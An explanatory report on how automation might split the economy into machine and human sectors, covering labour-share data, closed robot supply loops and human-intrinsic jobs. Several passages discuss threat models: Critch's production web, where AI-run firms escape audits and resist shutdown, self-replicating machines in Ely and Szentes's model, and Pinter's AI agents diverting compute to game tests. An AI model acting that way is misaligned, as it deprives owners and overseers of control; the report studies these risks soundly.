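# Separate Human and Machine Economies, and Human Dependence on Machines for Infrastructure and Survival

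## How today's economy depends on people

Separate human and machine economies are one possible outcome of automation by artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. Machines would do all the work of producing food, energy, goods and more machines, and people would earn money mainly in jobs where the customer wants a human. The idea interests economists and AI researchers because it concerns how people would get an income and how far their survival would depend on equipment they no longer run. In 2026, people still do a large part of the work behind nearly everything the economy produces, and they buy most of the final goods and services.

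### The circle of wages and spending

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, uses coffee as an example of how the economy works now. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers, baristas and many others built the supply chain and keep it going. Most of them do it for the pay. The coffee drinker, in turn, has money mainly from doing work that others will pay for. Firms pay wages, workers spend them on what firms sell, and firms decide what to make next based on what sells. Textbooks call this the circular flow of income.

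The circle gives people an influence that nobody has to organise. If coffee drinkers go over to tea, growers and cafés will follow them without a vote or a campaign. People also steer the economy on purpose, by striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work in a certain industry, but Kulveit and colleagues think the unplanned kind of steering matters more. In their view the economy serves human wants as well as it does largely because it needs humans, both to work and to buy. (It serves them unevenly, since a person with no money has no pull on it at all.)

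They support this with two figures for the United States: labour has received about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending is "fairly stable" at around 70%. The consumer figure is slightly high. Consumers spent at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), which is 68% of an economy of about $33 trillion.

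The claim that consumer spending is a stable share of GDP is more doubtful. In the annual series in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), the share starts at 74% in 1929, climbs to 82% in 1932, drops to 48% in 1944, stays near 60% from the early 1950s to about 1980, and then rises slowly to its present level. The wartime figure shows that an economy can run at full capacity while consumers buy less than half of its output, provided that another buyer, in that case the government, has the money.

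### Labour's share of income

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of land and capital, where capital means the machines, buildings, software and other produced things that firms use in production. The 60% figure for the labour share has held up less well, though how much less depends on whose measure is used.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labor share at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP, and excludes government, nonprofit institutions and households. The Bureau assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector, according to its *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

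The Commerce Department's figure is lower still. Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, from a peak of about 58% in 1970, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried as *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. This measure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' compensation, so it leaves a self-employed plumber's earnings out of labor's share.

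The 60% in Kulveit and colleagues appears to come from a third source, the Penn World Table, an international dataset. Where it has the data, it divides the income of the self-employed between labour and capital in the same proportion as in the rest of the economy, as *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century* (2024) describes. The drop from 60% to 53% or 49.6% is therefore partly due to a change in how the share is measured. The drop is still large within a single series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics series stood at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, as Phillips (2026) shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*.

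Wages do not cover everything consumers buy. Employees' pay and benefits come to about $16.4 trillion before tax (49.6% of $33 trillion), some $6 trillion less than consumer spending. Income from small businesses, dividends, rents, pensions, government benefits and borrowing makes up the difference. People without jobs already live on these other sources, but the sources still depend partly on work because taxes on wages fund a good part of government benefits.

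### Hammers and hands

Whether a machine helps or hurts the worker beside it depends on what it still needs the worker to do. Driving nails well takes both a hammer and a hand. If ten carpenters each have a hammer, an eleventh hammer is useless until another carpenter arrives. Economists call hammers and hands complements because having more of one makes the other more valuable. When hammers become cheap, builders run short of carpenters.

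Now suppose someone sells a machine that swings the hammer itself, works as fast as a carpenter and costs $5 an hour to run. This machine is a substitute, so a builder who can get enough of them has no reason to pay a carpenter more than about $5 an hour to drive nails.

Most machines so far have replaced some human work while making people more productive. The calculator took over arithmetic, but someone still had to know which calculation to do and what the answer meant, and people who knew that became more productive. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to show what they think is new about AI, which can increasingly choose the right calculation as well as do it. They call such technology "worker-replacing", following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz.

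CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* extends the hammer example to the factory that makes it. Hammer Co. employs people to shape the heads and handles, manage the plant, run the supply chain and keep the accounts. Then a technology company offers robots and AI agents that do all of this faster and for less. The boss likes her staff and would rather keep them, but her competitor buys the robots and most customers want the cheapest hammer, so she must automate too or go out of business.

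The story works only because the machines are better at *every* task in the factory. If they could do everything except judge whether a batch of steel is sound, Hammer Co. would need inspectors more than ever, and the inspectors could demand high pay. This is why full automation matters so much. Full automation means that machines can do every task people now do for pay, whether or not it is worth using them for all of it. For example, a café might still employ a human barista because its customers prefer one to an equally skilled machine.

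Complements and substitutes also explain why economists find the long stability of the labour share odd. John Maynard Keynes remarked on it in 1939, and Nicholas Kaldor listed it in 1961 among his "stylised facts" about growth. The effect of cheaper machinery on labour's share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms increase machinery per worker when machinery becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If they increase it by only 0.5%, their spending on machinery falls relative to wages, and labour's share goes up. If they increase it by 2%, labour's share goes down. The share stays the same only if they increase it by 1%. Machines have been getting cheaper for two hundred years, so a constant share requires either an elasticity that stayed near one through steam, electricity and computing, or other changes that happened to cancel out, and there is no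 theoretical reason to expect either.

Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, called the stability "incredibly surprising" in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The other guest, Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, offered a partial explanation, which was that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated. Even when a production line has no workers, people helped to build the line and to make the parts for the machines that built it. Across the whole supply chain of American computers and electronics, capital's contribution is around 50% and has been very steady. Trammell expects it to reach 100% for some goods, which he regards as a change in kind. He does not think this alone would determine the labour share of the whole economy, which also depends on what people then choose to spend their money on.

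### Has the share really fallen?

Some economists doubt that labour's share of income has fallen at all. Their best argument is that the measured fall comes from counting spending on software and research as investment. Suppose a country's income is 100 and workers get 60. If its statisticians reclassify 5 of software purchases from a running cost, like electricity, to investment, measured income rises to 105. The extra 5 counts as income from capital, so labour's share drops from 60% to 57% although nobody's pay has changed. The gap between the two methods widens as firms spend more on software and research. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng argue that this accounts for the entire measured decline in the United States, a claim that *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (2026) cites as a warning about such data.

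Imas likewise told Patel that the labor share has never fallen if the accounting is kept constant. He seems to have had in mind Atkeson's *Alternative Facts Regarding the Labor Share* (2020), which examines how different assumptions about firms' intangible investment change the result. CEPR (2024), a Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion by looking only at corporations and subtracting depreciation, the part of output that replaces worn-out equipment. On that basis, workers received 67.7% in 1947 and 67.8% in 2023.

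Other economists are not persuaded. One reply, *The Decline of the Labor Share is not Explained by the Capitalization*, states in its title that treating software and research as investment does not account for the drop. In a passage that Marginal Revolution (2019) quotes, David Autor and four co-authors consider objections about depreciation, housing, self-employment and intangibles, and still report a general consensus that the fall is "real and significant". In *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis (2024) found that the American labor share in 2022 was the lowest since the Great Depression.

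Measurement probably explains a good part of the long decline, but it seems to explain less of what has happened in the last few years. According to the Hindustan Times article, pre-tax corporate profits averaged 9% of domestic income in the year before the pandemic and reached a record 13.2% in the third quarter of 2026. CEPR's comparison stops in 2023, so it doesn't cover that record. Some of those profits are actually pay, because partners in law firms and hedge funds often take their earnings through businesses whose income the Commerce Department counts as profit. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, who raises this point, still thinks the main cause is that workers lack the leverage to bid up their wages.

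A smaller share need not mean smaller pay. Marginal Revolution's *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* (2026) accepts the decline for the sake of argument and points out that it does not have to reflect a transfer from workers to owners. American output per hour has risen 66% since the end of 2000 and real hourly compensation 25%, so workers got a thinner slice of a pie that had grown considerably. (Part of the gap comes from using different price indices for the two numbers.)

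### Machines and jobs in late 2026

AI systems now solve frontier problems in mathematics, write software and do serious scientific work. Companies also sell agents, which carry out a series of actions for a user instead of only answering questions. CBS News names Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Dots among the assistants meant to manage people's work and daily lives. Robots are further behind. CBS News says further advances could bring robots that beat people at building houses, mining or packing boxes, and Patel likewise discusses what would follow "if robotics is solved". Human physical labor therefore remains essential to food, water, energy, housing, transport, medicine and the industry that supplies them.

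Employment has held up so far. Two centuries ago, the economist David Ricardo worried that machinery would put people out of work. Imas observes that machines took nearly all the jobs Ricardo knew, but that the share of Americans of prime working age with a job in 2026 is the highest on record apart from the peak in 2000. Automated goods became cheap, and people spent the savings on services that other people provided. Unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million in September.

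However, output has begun to grow faster than hours worked. In the third quarter, output outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours at 0.1%. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm, saw the same pattern in the previous quarter and lists early effects of AI as one possible cause, along with ordinary efficiency gains and better use of existing staff. Loukas Karabarbounis suggests that AI could already be lowering labour's share of income without reducing employment, because it can do some tasks that highly paid people used to do. A computer science graduate, for example, may still find a job but earn less. Profits have also shifted towards firms that need few workers. Last year Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about six times as much profit as Walmart with fewer than a tenth as many employees.

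Investment contributed more to growth that quarter than consumer spending did. Of the 4.3% annual rate, investment contributed 3.74 percentage points and consumer spending 2.78, while trade subtracted 3.21, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q3 2026 GDP Second Estimate* (2026). This happens for a while in any investment boom, and firms normally invest so they can sell to households later. If firms were building mostly for one another, growth would depend less on sales to households.

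None of these numbers amounts to large-scale replacement of workers, but slow replacement might be hard to spot. Imas complains that nobody properly tracks which jobs are appearing and disappearing, and that the government's database of occupations and their tasks is poor and rarely updated.

### The two claims

In Patel's sketch of full automation, machines would build factories, do research and supply other machines, with no reason to involve people. People would still pay one another for things they want from a human, and would spend some of their money on machine-made goods. This report examines the claim that the economy could divide in this way into a *machine economy*, where machines do all the work, including making and repairing other machines, and a *human economy*, where people earn money by working for other people.

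The other claim is that people could come to depend on the machine economy to survive. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and that if the systems then fail, there may be no one left who can repair them. People depend on a system in this sense if losing it would seriously harm them because no working substitute would be ready in time.

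## Whether machines could supply one another without people

People could still run the companies in a machine economy, own them and buy what they make. Labour, management, ownership and final demand (buying something to use it, rather than to process and resell it) are separate roles. A vending machine sells drinks without a shopkeeper, but people choose where to put it, collect the profit and drink the drinks. What people lose depends on which role they drop out of. If machines take over labour, wages disappear. If people also stopped owning the companies, they would lose the profits, and if nobody sold to people, there would be no commercial reason to grow food.

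### A battery company without people

In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016) imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars and loses its people one role at a time. At first, its inventor believes that technology improves human life, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a very big yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A suburban mother buys one of the cars and drives her child to soccer practice.

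The company then replaces its workers with robots, its chief executive with a superintelligent program, and its inventor with a genetic algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the best ones. All of these decisions make sense if the aim is profit. Then a venture capital fund run by an algorithm buys the company, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, it would create what Alexander calls an ascended economy, in which automated banks lend to automated companies that supply other automated companies. This economy would open mines, build roads and record strong growth without benefiting anyone.

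The profit motive better explains why machines would replace employees than why they would replace owners and customers. A company can cut costs by replacing a welder or an executive, but not by replacing its owner, who would also have to agree to sell the company or give it away. Customers are even harder to replace because the company doesn't employ them. They would have to run out of money, or other buyers would have to outbid them.

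Alexander's examples show that management is much easier to automate than ownership. One was the DAO, a leaderless investment fund that allocated money according to its members' votes. He imagined combining it with a program that was good at picking investments, so that people would send in money and get back more a few years later, but those people would still own the returns. His hypothetical ride-hailing app comes closer to having no owner. It would still serve human passengers, but it would take their fares in bitcoin and pay a bounty to anyone who supplied the computing power to run it, so it could keep running even if the police arrested the programmer.

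### Steel and mining robots

Alexander's smallest ascended economy has only two companies. One uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells its product for money, or for the other's product if the price is low enough. They could therefore keep trading even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. This is a closed loop, a set of automated firms that supply one another with everything they need to keep running and grow.

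Suppose a robot mines 3 tonnes of steel a year, takes 10 tonnes to build and lasts 5 years. A thousand robots then mine 3,000 tonnes in a year, which is enough for 300 new robots, while about 200 old ones wear out. The stock rises to 1,100. That is growth of 10% a year, so the number of robots doubles roughly every seven years. (If every robot lasted exactly five years, growth would be nearer 15%, because most robots in a growing stock are young.)

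Phil Trammell gives the general rule in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In percentage terms it is

growth = *sA* − *δ*

where *A* is the number of robots that one robot can build in a year if it does nothing else, *δ* is the fraction of robots that wear out each year, and *s* is the fraction of their effort that goes into building more robots. Here *A* is 0.3 and *δ* is 0.2, so with *s* = 1 the stock grows by 0.1, or 10%. If the companies sold a third of the steel to people, *s* would fall to two thirds and growth would stop.

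Now suppose each new robot needs one part that only people can make, and people make 500 of these parts a year. The table shows the number of robots with and without this requirement.

| Year | No human-made part | One human-made part per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,611 | 1,611 |
| 10 | 2,594 | 2,202 |
| 20 | 6,727 | 2,468 |
| 50 | 117,391 | 2,500 |

For the first few years the part doesn't limit the number of robots, because people make more than enough parts. The number of robots then levels off at 2,500, because 500 wear out every year and people make only enough parts to replace those. The robots mine 7,500 tonnes of steel a year, but the robot company can use only 5,000, so steel becomes cheap and the part becomes expensive. The people who make the part can then demand high pay.

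Better technology also affects the two cases very differently. If each robot could mine 4 tonnes a year instead of 3, the closed loop would keep growing at 20% a year instead of 10%. The loop that needs the human part would reach 2,500 robots slightly sooner but would still stop growing there. A supply chain that is 99% automated can therefore be much more like today's economy than like a fully automated one.

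The company has every reason to design out the human part, since it is the expensive part, and its customers are unlikely to object. Forethought argues that labour would stay necessary in making capital goods only if people had a strong preference for human work deep in the supply chain, and hardly anyone minds who machined a bearing in the robot that mined the ore for their car's steel. Patel adds that people may be awkward to include even when they are cheap. Machines could communicate in forms people cannot read and work thousands of times faster, so a person who did the last tenth of a job could hold up the rest. Firms therefore have a motive to remove people from production entirely, but they may not find a way to do it, and a single part that still required human work would be enough to prevent it.

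### Critch's production web

An economy needs much more than a mine and a robot factory. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes a fuller scenario, which he calls the production web. It begins with software that analyses a company's cash flow, workflows and messages to help its managers. The managers discover that it can direct their staff and even settle disputes without them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry, and some companies replace their chief executives with it.

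The most automated companies now negotiate faster than anyone else and increasingly deal with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities link up with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, electricity, a site and some 3D printers to start with. The network of companies can then run without input from any company outside it. One member later develops software that does engineering, including upgrading the management software, and within a few years nearly all the human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

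At first people do very well because goods are plentiful and cheap. But each company pursues something like maximum production in its industry. Its software learned from whatever made businesses productive in the early days, and nobody can tell exactly what it aims for. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because judges look for harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people rely on the web of companies for their basic needs and can't stop it. The companies no longer have to please people, and the machines eventually use up the land, water and air that people need.

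One could object that banks and governments would adapt, so Critch wrote a variant in which they do. Some banks automate to keep up, and the companies move their business to them. Regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend, why they spend it and how society will benefit. Then a few countries relax the rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either do the same or lose significance. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

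In another variant, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a much faster one, automated organisations start by brokering deals for a digital currency, and within about a year they are covering the Earth with factories that build factories.

Critch thinks all the versions have the same outcome because competition drives them. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever people, firms or programs carry out the steps. Fixing or shutting down one AI company would be like holding back one friend while the others keep walking. Critch would also reduce the competitive pressure itself, just as it is sometimes easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to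 persuade one member.

The restaurant comparison works well for the first half of the story. A firm that refuses to automate loses customers to its rivals, as Hammer Co. does, whichever department the rivals automate first. The comparison is not enough for the second half, because competition explains why a company would replace its managers but not why it would stop paying its shareholders or selling to people with money. Several stories share this ending, but one person wrote them all, so their agreement is weak evidence for it.

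### Owners, ore and customers

Alexander himself saw a reason why closed loops shouldn't form. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other buyers. The next companies sold to those companies, and so on. However long the chain gets, each company in it exists because of some human want at the end. Ownership also leads back to people. A fund may own a fund that owns a company, but a person originally put up the money, so people are the "stockholders of last resort". Someone rich could pay for a loop that served nobody, but they would have no obvious reason to.

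He allowed for accidents. Two pricing programs once fell into a sort of loop, harmless in this case, and bid a book about fly genetics up to more than $20 million because each set its price by the other's. He worried more about long chains. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and a consumer, and each serves the next slightly badly, the mine could end up doing something pointless. If every link were 99% faithful to the purpose of the next and nothing corrected the errors as they multiplied, only 37% of the original purpose would survive a hundred links. Markets do correct some errors, because a company that receives the wrong steel complains or buys elsewhere before the mistake travels further. The calculation is more worrying for purposes that no buyer checks.

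The economist Robert Murphy objected more bluntly in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016) that steel comes from iron ore, and that Alexander had assumed the ore belonged either to nobody or to the companies in the loop. If people own the ore, the robots cannot multiply without their permission. In the example above, mine owners could cut growth to zero by charging a royalty of one tonne in every three, or charge less and earn a growing income. Murphy would also assign property rights in space to deal with robots spreading there.

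A reader of Murphy replied that the robots could buy the mines, since they would be very good at producing things people want and could trade those things for land. This seems right if robots, or anything other than a person, can own what they receive. Each sale would be voluntary and might leave the seller better off, but the owners as a group would give up the only thing that let them refuse the robots. If people own the robots, the mines have only passed from some people to others. Murphy's argument therefore works against a supply loop that forms without people's knowledge, but it offers little protection if people sell their mines or if someone deliberately frees machines and gives them property.

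Automating consumption is also stranger than automating work. A company that replaces a driver still gets its deliveries, and for less money. If machines bought batteries for no further purpose, someone would have to fund the purchases and get nothing back. Investors sometimes fund industries that mostly sell to one another, but the boom collapses when the final customers don't appear. This is a good reason to doubt that a series of profitable decisions would eliminate consumption. An owner who wants growth for its own sake could still fund such purchases, however, and such owners could come to dominate if they saved more than everyone else.

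If machines began supplying one another without people, national accounts might not show it. Patel asked Trammell how GDP would record a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that travels to other stars and builds copies of itself. Trammell answered that GDP counts only final consumption and investment, so the treatment would depend on whether the probe counted in the accounts as a person who owns itself. Similarly, a machine on Earth that orders spare parts adds to a company's costs or investment as long as somebody owns the company, and it becomes a consumer only when it has its own money.

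### Would it be enough if AI served its owners?

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their owners or users intend), thought Critch's story depended on a failure of alignment that Critch had not explained. An aligned company, he argued, could automate everything, join the web and produce as efficiently as any of its rivals. It would then hand the proceeds to its shareholders, who could buy whatever they liked, including clean water. He asked how the shareholders ended up with nothing, and why an aligned chief executive would not tell the board where things were heading.

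Critch answered that the board would have given up those conversations. At first the automated executive checks in regularly, and the board corrects it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to hold fewer of them. The executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Each board would like the others to stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, with small shortfalls that add up. A process with a 99.99% chance of getting each step right has practically no chance of getting a million steps right in a row.

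Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a textbook case of misalignment. He also doubted that caring about people would cost a company much. Suppose everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and one group reinvests 95%, spending the rest on human needs. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold, the group's share of it would have fallen by about half. Simple compounding gives a smaller loss, of about 31%. Either loss is modest for a group that spends five times as much of its income on people. However, Christiano's numbers cover only differences in saving. Critch had in mind the speed a company gains when nobody has to approve its decisions, which could be worth much more than four percentage points of reinvestment.

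Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, thought governments would have the strength and the motive to stop the competition. If their own AI advisers were honest, leaders would hear well in advance that it was likely to kill them. The United States, its allies and China produce a large share of the world's output and an even larger share of its AI and computing, and they already regulate companies and invade small countries over much less. Critch, who was less confident, put the chance that two or more cultures would give up control of their technology until humanity died out at 10% or more this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single AI system.

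Christiano seems to be right on the narrower point. The production web harms its owners only if the software at some stage stops doing what they want, so AI that reliably stayed aligned would prevent Critch's ending. Critch's reply is still useful because it gives a reason why owners might knowingly accept less reliable AI. Much therefore depends on the cost of checking. If a small team can confirm in a couple of days that an automated executive still follows the board's wishes, few boards will skip it. If checking takes months and a rival can do without, many will be tempted. (None of this helps people who own no shares, since an aligned company serves its owners.)

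### Machines that copy their own code

Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes built a model in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to examine whether markets could eliminate machines that prioritize their own expansion. In the model, machines use a limited supply of electricity to produce both consumption goods and new machines. Each machine's software contains a number, *h*. The machine first makes *h* new machines, copying its software into each, and then uses any remaining electricity to produce goods for people.

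In the efficient economy *h* is 1, so each machine replaces itself and uses its remaining capacity to make consumption goods. Suppose a copying error produces a machine with *h* = 1.01. It makes 1% more copies of itself than its neighbours do, and all its copies inherit the error. If nothing held them back, each original mutant would have about a thousand descendants after 700 generations. In the mining example, this would mean that some robots had started using steel to build more robots when their owners meant to sell it.

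If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices hold back machines with *h* above 1. These machines sell for nothing, so a firm that has one earns nothing from its extra offspring and gives it less electricity. It then reproduces too slowly to take over. This requires a separate price for every type of machine, but no regulator.

Ely and Szentes then let buyers see only a noisy measure of how many machines each machine has produced. Unless the measure is perfect, the only stable outcome is one where machines produce only machines and people consume nothing. This happens because small deviations from normal production are hard to detect. Suppose the measure can be off by up to 0.1, with large errors rarer than small ones. A machine with *h* = 1.01 might then give a reading too high for any normal machine about 0.5% of the time. For a machine with *h* = 1.005, the reproductive advantage is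 half as large, but the chance of such a reading falls to a quarter, or about 0.125%. As deviations get smaller, the chance of detection shrinks faster than the advantage, so prices cannot stop the smallest ones, and many small steps lead to the extreme outcome.

People in this model still control the electricity and can unplug any machine. This power doesn't protect them, because each firm acts alone and takes prices as given, and the model contains no government that could act for everyone. The model also assumes that nobody can edit the software, which is probably its most important assumption. A robot maker would normally install software from a master copy, so an error in one robot would not pass to the robots it builds, and engineers could correct the master. Friederich and Boudry's *The Selfish Machine* argues that evolution need not favour selfish machines, even in a ruthless market,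 when people with foresight choose which AI systems to copy, because they can select for obedience as breeders of domestic animals do. Friederich and Boudry agree that the danger would be grave if AI systems reproduced without supervision. The drift in Ely and Szentes's model is therefore mainly a risk for an economy that has already stopped checking what its machines copy, and it is most likely to start with AI systems that train other AI systems.

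A newer model, in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) by Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements, gives prices a larger role. It covers companies whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to a task that the owners didn't authorise, such as scoring well on a test without doing the real work. The agents also care somewhat about profit. Diversion reduces companies' demand for workers, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining honest AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that would destroy part of the economy's output. That risk makes honest work less rewarding but doesn't lower the test score, which can push the economy into a state with a lot of diversion.

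Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers imply little diversion for now. This method is rough, as he more or less acknowledges. The main restraint on diversion in his model works through a fall in human wages. A closed loop has no human wages, so that restraint would be missing where people had the least direct control. The prices of goods might still limit diversion somewhat. In his version with two industries, a shortage of one industry's product raises its price and can draw that industry's agents back to honest production.

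### How far supply chains are from closing

Unstaffed factories are a poor guide to how close a loop is to closing, because their suppliers may still employ people. Suppose a hypothetical factory with no workers sells a component for $100, spends $40 on materials and $30 on replacing worn-out machines, and keeps $30 as profit. If half the cost of the materials and machines goes to wages further up the supply chain, workers earn $35 of the $100 and capital's share is 65%. Trammell calls this the network-adjusted capital share, and it must be 100% for the loop to be closed.

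The figure he gave Patel for American computers and electronics, around 50%, suggests that even a highly automated industry is only about halfway to running without people. But because it measures cost, it can overstate or understate how close the industry is. The part that only people could make held the robot stock at 2,500, however small its initial share of the cost. Higher profits for a chipmaker would raise capital's share without replacing any workers. But a general-purpose robot could replace people at many points in the supply chain at about the same time, and a share that had been steady for decades might then rise very quickly.

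Past patterns of growth and invention are good evidence that the loop used to be open. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that if labour were no longer a bottleneck, the world would already be full of factories that in effect replicate themselves, and each advance in technology could permanently raise the growth rate, as better mining did in the closed loop. The leading economies have instead grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. They also note that inventors mostly try to save labour. If a hundred workers and a thousand robots did equivalent work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. This evidence doesn't show much about how quickly the loop might close, because growth would speed up only once the last bottlenecks had gone.

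Building the machine economy still takes many people. Fortune (2026) reports that data centres are keeping American construction and manufacturing busy, and quotes a Chicago manager who told the Federal Reserve that the industry would be in recession without them. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and net imports of the large computers used for AI have risen sharply. A country could automate all its factories and still rely on foreign workers, so whether machines can supply one another without people has to be judged across global supply chains.

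Software is further along, since AI already helps to train AI. AI is also replacing people as a supplier of office work. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said that AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. But those workers still decide what they want done, and their employers pay for it. Likewise, an AI agent that orders ink for an office takes over part of a purchasing manager's job, but the office still pays for the ink and uses it.

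## Goods and services people want from other people

Even if machines could supply one another with everything, people could still earn money from customers who want a person to do the work. Phil Trammell calls a good or service a "human-intrinsic good" if it is worth more to the buyer because a person provides it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls the sector that sells such goods "relational". He has in mind nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff more than artists.

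### Replacing the person

A good is human-intrinsic if buyers would pay less for the same product when a machine provides it instead of a person. Suppose a customer would pay $5 for a coffee from a barista and $4 for the same coffee served just as quickly and politely by a machine. The human premium is then $1. If the customer would pay less because the machine burns the milk, the difference is not a human premium, since a better machine would eliminate it.

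A plough horse fails the test. A farmer who used one wanted a ploughed field, and a field ploughed by a tractor was worth just as much. The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in 1983 that human workers would lose their importance in the same way, in a passage quoted by Korinek and Juelfs (2023), in *Preparing for the Non-Existent Future of Work*. Imas told Patel that his own theory works only if people differ from horses in this respect, so that taking the person away makes the output itself less valuable. (Some horses pass a similar test. Motorcycles are faster, but racegoers wouldn't accept them as a replacement.)

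Whether a buyer needs a person or could use a machine depends on what the buyer wants. Someone who wants a particular friend's affection gets nothing from a machine that imitates it, but someone who only wants company in the evening might be satisfied with one. A believer who thinks that only an ordained person can grant absolution needs a priest, but another member of the congregation may come mainly for a good sermon, which a machine might be able to write. Spectators clearly want human athletes, because they watch sprints even though they have always known that a car would win.

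A human-intrinsic good supports a job only when the premium customers will pay for a person is bigger than the extra cost of employing one. If a barista adds $2 to the cost of each cup, a customer who would pay only $1 more for human service will buy from the machine.

Imas would measure the premium by asking people to choose between versions of a service that differ in price and in which tasks a machine does, then working out from their choices how much they value having a person do each task. Market researchers call this conjoint analysis. He told Patel that the data don't exist, so nobody can yet make a reliable list of relational jobs.

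### Jobs that only look human-intrinsic

People will keep some jobs for a while even if customers don't care who does them. For example, the law may require a pharmacist to supervise the sale of certain drugs. If customers would happily collect the same pills from a machine at the same price after the rule was repealed, then the rule was protecting the job. Such a job could last for decades, but it depends on politics rather than on what customers want.

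Other buyers want a person who can be held liable. A developer may want an engineer to sign off the plans for a bridge so that there is someone to sue if it falls down. If the developer would be just as happy with a machine's plans and an insurer who promised the same compensation, the engineer's signature is a form of insurance. A criminal defendant might want a human judge even if a machine made no more mistakes and the state paid generously for each one, because she wants a person to answer for the decision and money can't replace that. The judge would then be providing a human-intrinsic service.

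People will also do work that machines could do but that isn't worth automating. If a gutter-cleaning robot costs $60 an hour and a person costs $40, a householder will hire the person. When the robot's price falls to $30, the householder will switch to the robot without regret.

People can easily confuse work that involves dealing with others with work that customers want a person to do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*, describes a data scientist at a medical nonprofit who used ChatGPT to build a calculator of cancer patients' survival risk. The prototype took about a month, and bringing it to the public took four years. Lichtenberg attributes the delay to the "relational aspect" of the work, but the causes he lists are legal review, grant submissions and dealings with the National Institutes of Health. None of these shows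 that a patient would pay more for a risk estimate made by a person.

Korinek and Juelfs are more sceptical about this category than Imas is. They list seven objections to the idea that machines will make workers economically redundant. The last is that customers may prefer human service providers, and they call the jobs this would preserve "nostalgic". The word suits a customer who misses the way shops used to be, but it suits the defendant or the racegoer less well, since neither wants a person out of nostalgia.

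### Paying for what others cannot have

Imas bases part of his case on the pleasure of owning something that other people want and can't get. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested for this with a custom T-shirt. They brought 118 people into a laboratory in groups of four, six or eight and gave each person $15 for an unrelated task. Participants wrote down the most they would pay for the shirt. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and everyone who had written a higher number bought the shirt at that price. Participants gain nothing under this rule by overstating or understating that amount, so their answers should be honest.

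In half of the experiment, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar some of the group from buying. The median offer among those who could still buy was $5, compared with $2.50 when nobody was barred, which is the doubling Imas often mentions. The average offer rose less, by about $1.69, or nearly 50%.

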